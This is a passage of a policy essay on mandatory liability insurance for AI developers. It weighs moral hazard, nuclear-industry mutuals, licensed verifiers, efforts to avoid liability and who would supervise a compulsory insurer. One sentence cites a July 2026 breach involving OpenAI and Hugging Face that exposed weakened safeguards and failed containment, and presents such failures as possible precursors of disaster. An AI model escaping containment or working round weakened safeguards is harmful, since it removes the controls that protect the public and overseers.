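A mandate would also affect the largest companies differently from small ones. Google could pay $2 billion itself, so a $2 billion policy would mostly cover losses that Google would otherwise pay. That could make it less careful unless the insurer monitored it closely. Trout still recommends insuring such companies, because they may neglect rare disasters in the race for market share, optimistic founders may underestimate the risk of such disasters, and one developer's accident could ruin the reputation of the whole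 industry.

### Do insurers reduce harm overall?

Legal scholars have long debated whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators that set standards and monitor behavior, and to courts that investigate who caused a loss. In Trout's summary, they expect insurers to prevent harm because every claim prevented after the premium is set adds to profit, and because safer clients let an insurer lower its prices and win business from rivals. Car insurers even lobbied the government to require airbags.

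*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, explains why insurers often don't do more to make their clients safer. Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 teaching the scan reader's developer how to test its updates. The following year, a rival that paid nothing for the training can offer the developer the lower premium that its better testing justifies. Insurers that expect this won't invest much in making clients safer. Abraham and Schwarcz, who also co-wrote the critical studies of cyber insurance, accept that specialist insurers can be effective.

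Trout tries to settle the dispute by asking how companies would behave without insurance. If customers, courts and self-interest already make a company careful enough, an insurer can't improve much and may well do harm. If the company is far too careless, perhaps because it couldn't pay the damages a court would award, an insurer has more to correct. An article from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a homeowner who doesn't consider that fireproofing a house also protects the neighbors. An insurer that covers most of the street would save money on all of the houses.

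The mixed evidence that Trout collects mostly fits this theory. Insurance against small, frequent pollution seems to have had little benefit or even made companies more careless, while insurance against large spills and leaks seems to have made them more careful. In one of the studies, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20 percent after a state closed its public cleanup fund and tank owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk. Both arrangements paid for cleanups, so the difference probably came from the pricing.

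Car insurance, which Weil offers as a model for AI, has a less encouraging record. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that moral hazard from car insurance increased traffic deaths in the United States. A newer study that Trout cites found that drivers became 30 percent safer when they let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average when they signed up, so the same offer might not work on reckless drivers. Together, the studies suggest that insurance makes people less careful unless the insurer can monitor their behavior and set premiums accordingly.

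Trout expects insurers to have less effect when a product harms its own buyers, because buyers avoid products they know are dangerous. The clinic's patients didn't choose its scan reader and usually can't tell how good it is, so an insurer has more to correct than it would with a faulty power drill. But the insurer would also have to think a $1 million policy was worth the effort.

### Nuclear power and the case for mutuals

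The strongest precedent for Trout's plan is the American nuclear industry, which has had two kinds of specialist insurer. American Nuclear Insurers, run by ordinary insurance companies, covers harm to the public and sends its own engineers to inspect power plants. It was already insuring the industry in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurer may have prevented other accidents, but nobody can know how many.

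After the accident, the plants' owners realized that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and sends their operators report cards, and a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An owner must belong to the institute to buy a policy from the mutual, and inspections affect the owner's premium. Trout calls this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself and takes it as evidence that mutuals prevent losses better than other insurers do.

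The comparison isn't quite fair. The mutual mainly covers damage to the owners' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, which the owners would want to prevent no matter who owned the insurer. Government regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, and Trout acknowledges that the regulators' power to revoke licenses helped the institute deal with owners that ignored it.

Mutuals have worked well in other industries too. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, a Transformer article by writers from AIUC, describes the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build with brick. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals even though they could buy ordinary malpractice insurance. CRICO, whose questions led to Harvard's anesthesia standards, belonged to the hospitals it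 insured.

But owning the insurer doesn't automatically make policyholders strict with one another. The doctor-owned insurers of the 1980s very seldom restricted a doctor's practice.

A mutual for AI developers would have a harder job than the nuclear one. Most electric utilities served separate areas, so they lost little by telling each other about a faulty valve. AI developers compete for the same customers and might not want a rival's engineers to inspect an unreleased model. There are also far fewer AI developers than utilities. If five developers split a $2 billion payout equally, each would owe $400 million.

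Oxford Law Blogs suggests another way to get developers to cooperate, which is to make every major developer legally liable for part of the damage from any one developer's catastrophe. They would then have a reason to monitor one another and might form a mutual insurer voluntarily. Weil also supports shared liability for losses too large to insure. Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt this approach. Trout points out that Congress made reactor owners share the cost of large accidents in 1975, but the owners didn't start to police one another effectively until after Three Mile Island.

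### Would insurers compete by lowering their standards?

Weil's main argument against licensed verifiers is that developers would usually choose and pay them, so a verifier that failed too many developers would lose business. An insurer that approves a dangerous developer, by contrast, has to pay for the damage. Weil recognizes that manufacturers also pay Underwriters Laboratories, but says this works because a faulty toaster would injure the people who bought it, while frontier AI can injure people who never bought it.

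CSIS replies that rating agencies, the usual example of this conflict of interest, were unsupervised before 2008, whereas verifiers would need a public license. The Connecticut and Ohio rules also stop verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they inspect or working for them. These rules would prevent the most blatant conflicts, but a verifier would still depend on its clients for future fees. Weil adds that a government would need technical expertise to catch lenient verifiers, and that the main argument for having verifiers is that governments lack this expertise.

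CSIS argues more convincingly that an insurer relying on a verifier's report would still have its own money at stake. But this is true only if injured people can win in court. Ohio's bill would make it very hard to win against a verified company, so the company's insurer could charge little and ask few questions even if the verifier had been careless. Connecticut's weaker legal benefit would leave the insurer with more to lose.

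Insurers can be lenient too. Trout says that insurers entering a new market sometimes charge too little to win customers and collect data, and that a mandate open to financially weak insurers could start a race to the bottom. This is a reason for both the rating requirement and the single insurer. With no rivals, the insurer could also keep the benefit of the safety research it paid for.

A monopoly insurer could have its own reason to keep standards low. Under negligence law, a court usually judges a developer against what other developers do. If the insurer helps one developer adopt a better safeguard, the others it covers may become easier to sue. Trout therefore prefers *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The insurer would then save money on every injury it prevented.

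Insurers have too little at stake in the largest disasters, because their losses stop at the policy limit. An insurer with a $2 billion policy has no financial reason to reward a precaution that would reduce the damage from $100 billion to $10 billion. Weil concedes that premiums wouldn't reflect the most extreme risks, but argues that the precautions against them overlap with those against ordinary claims. In July 2026 a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, exposed weakened safeguards and failed containment. A much worse accident could begin with the same failures, so an insurer that made developers fix them to avoid ordinary claims would also reduce the risk of a disaster.

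### Fewer lawsuits without fewer injuries

An insurer can save money by preventing injuries or by making it harder for injured people to win claims. Suppose the scan reader's developer could halve its chance of paying that $1 million by spending $10,000 on lawyers who rewrite its contracts and tell staff what not to put in writing. That would save the insurer $50,000, the same as the $30,000 of testing would. The insurer would therefore have good reason to recommend the lawyers first, although patients would be no safer.

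Insurance has led to efforts to avoid liability instead of preventing harm before. Trout cites the lawyers who discouraged written reports after cyberattacks, and research on insurance against employment claims, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits instead of treating workers fairly. Clear and strict liability would help, because a developer couldn't escape it by destroying evidence of its carelessness. The developer could still hide evidence that its software had caused the injury, so strict liability works best if the law also requires companies to keep and disclose records.

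Many injuries never lead to a claim. In the Harvard study, only 1.5 percent of patients injured by negligence made one. Testing saved the insurer $50,000 in the earlier example because every loss became a claim. At the Harvard rate, it would save $750, so the insurer couldn't offer a discount anywhere near $30,000, even if it knew that the testing would prevent serious injuries.

Making insurance compulsory does nothing about this by itself. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. Trout also says that insurers will always struggle with harm that is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or has no clear cause. If an AI system that reads scans misses slightly more bleeds than a good radiologist does, the resulting harm could have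 all three features.

For near-disasters, Weil suggests that courts award punitive damages based on the catastrophe that almost happened. Developers would then pay for risks that nobody could otherwise sue over in time. But courts could award these damages only if someone was harmed and able to sue, and some states, including California and New York, don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages. In those states, the developer would have a reason to be careful, but its insurer would not have to include those damages in the premium.

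### Who would supervise the insurer?

A compulsory insurer could shut down a developer by refusing to cover it. This would give it more power than an ordinary malpractice insurer, because a doctor refused by one insurer can usually find cover elsewhere. The nuclear industry shows how such power can work. According to Trout, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations once got a plant owner's two top executives removed by leaking damaging information to federal regulators. This may well have made the plant safer, but the institute was an unelected body.

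A mutual of AI developers could also use safety as an excuse to keep out a new competitor. Trout argues that a ban on captives would protect smaller companies, because it would stop the largest developers from insuring themselves and leaving the rest without cover. But the smaller companies would then depend on a mutual that the large developers might control. A law could reduce this danger by giving rejected companies a right to appeal, or by letting them buy cover from a joint underwriting association at a higher price.

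Private regulators can also weaken public ones if officials decide they no longer need their own experts. Trout considers this concern justified. But he argues that the threat of government action often keeps private regulators honest, and that governments have sometimes turned insurers' safety ideas into law. The threat of government action is believable only if the government understands the technology well enough to act.

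Weil's plan has the same problem. Weil says the government could supervise insurers without expertise in AI, but also calls for public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums don't reflect, and someone in government would have to know which risks those are. Weil would also make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, which would let outside experts do some of the checking. Developers would probably object to publishing details that could help a rival or an attacker.
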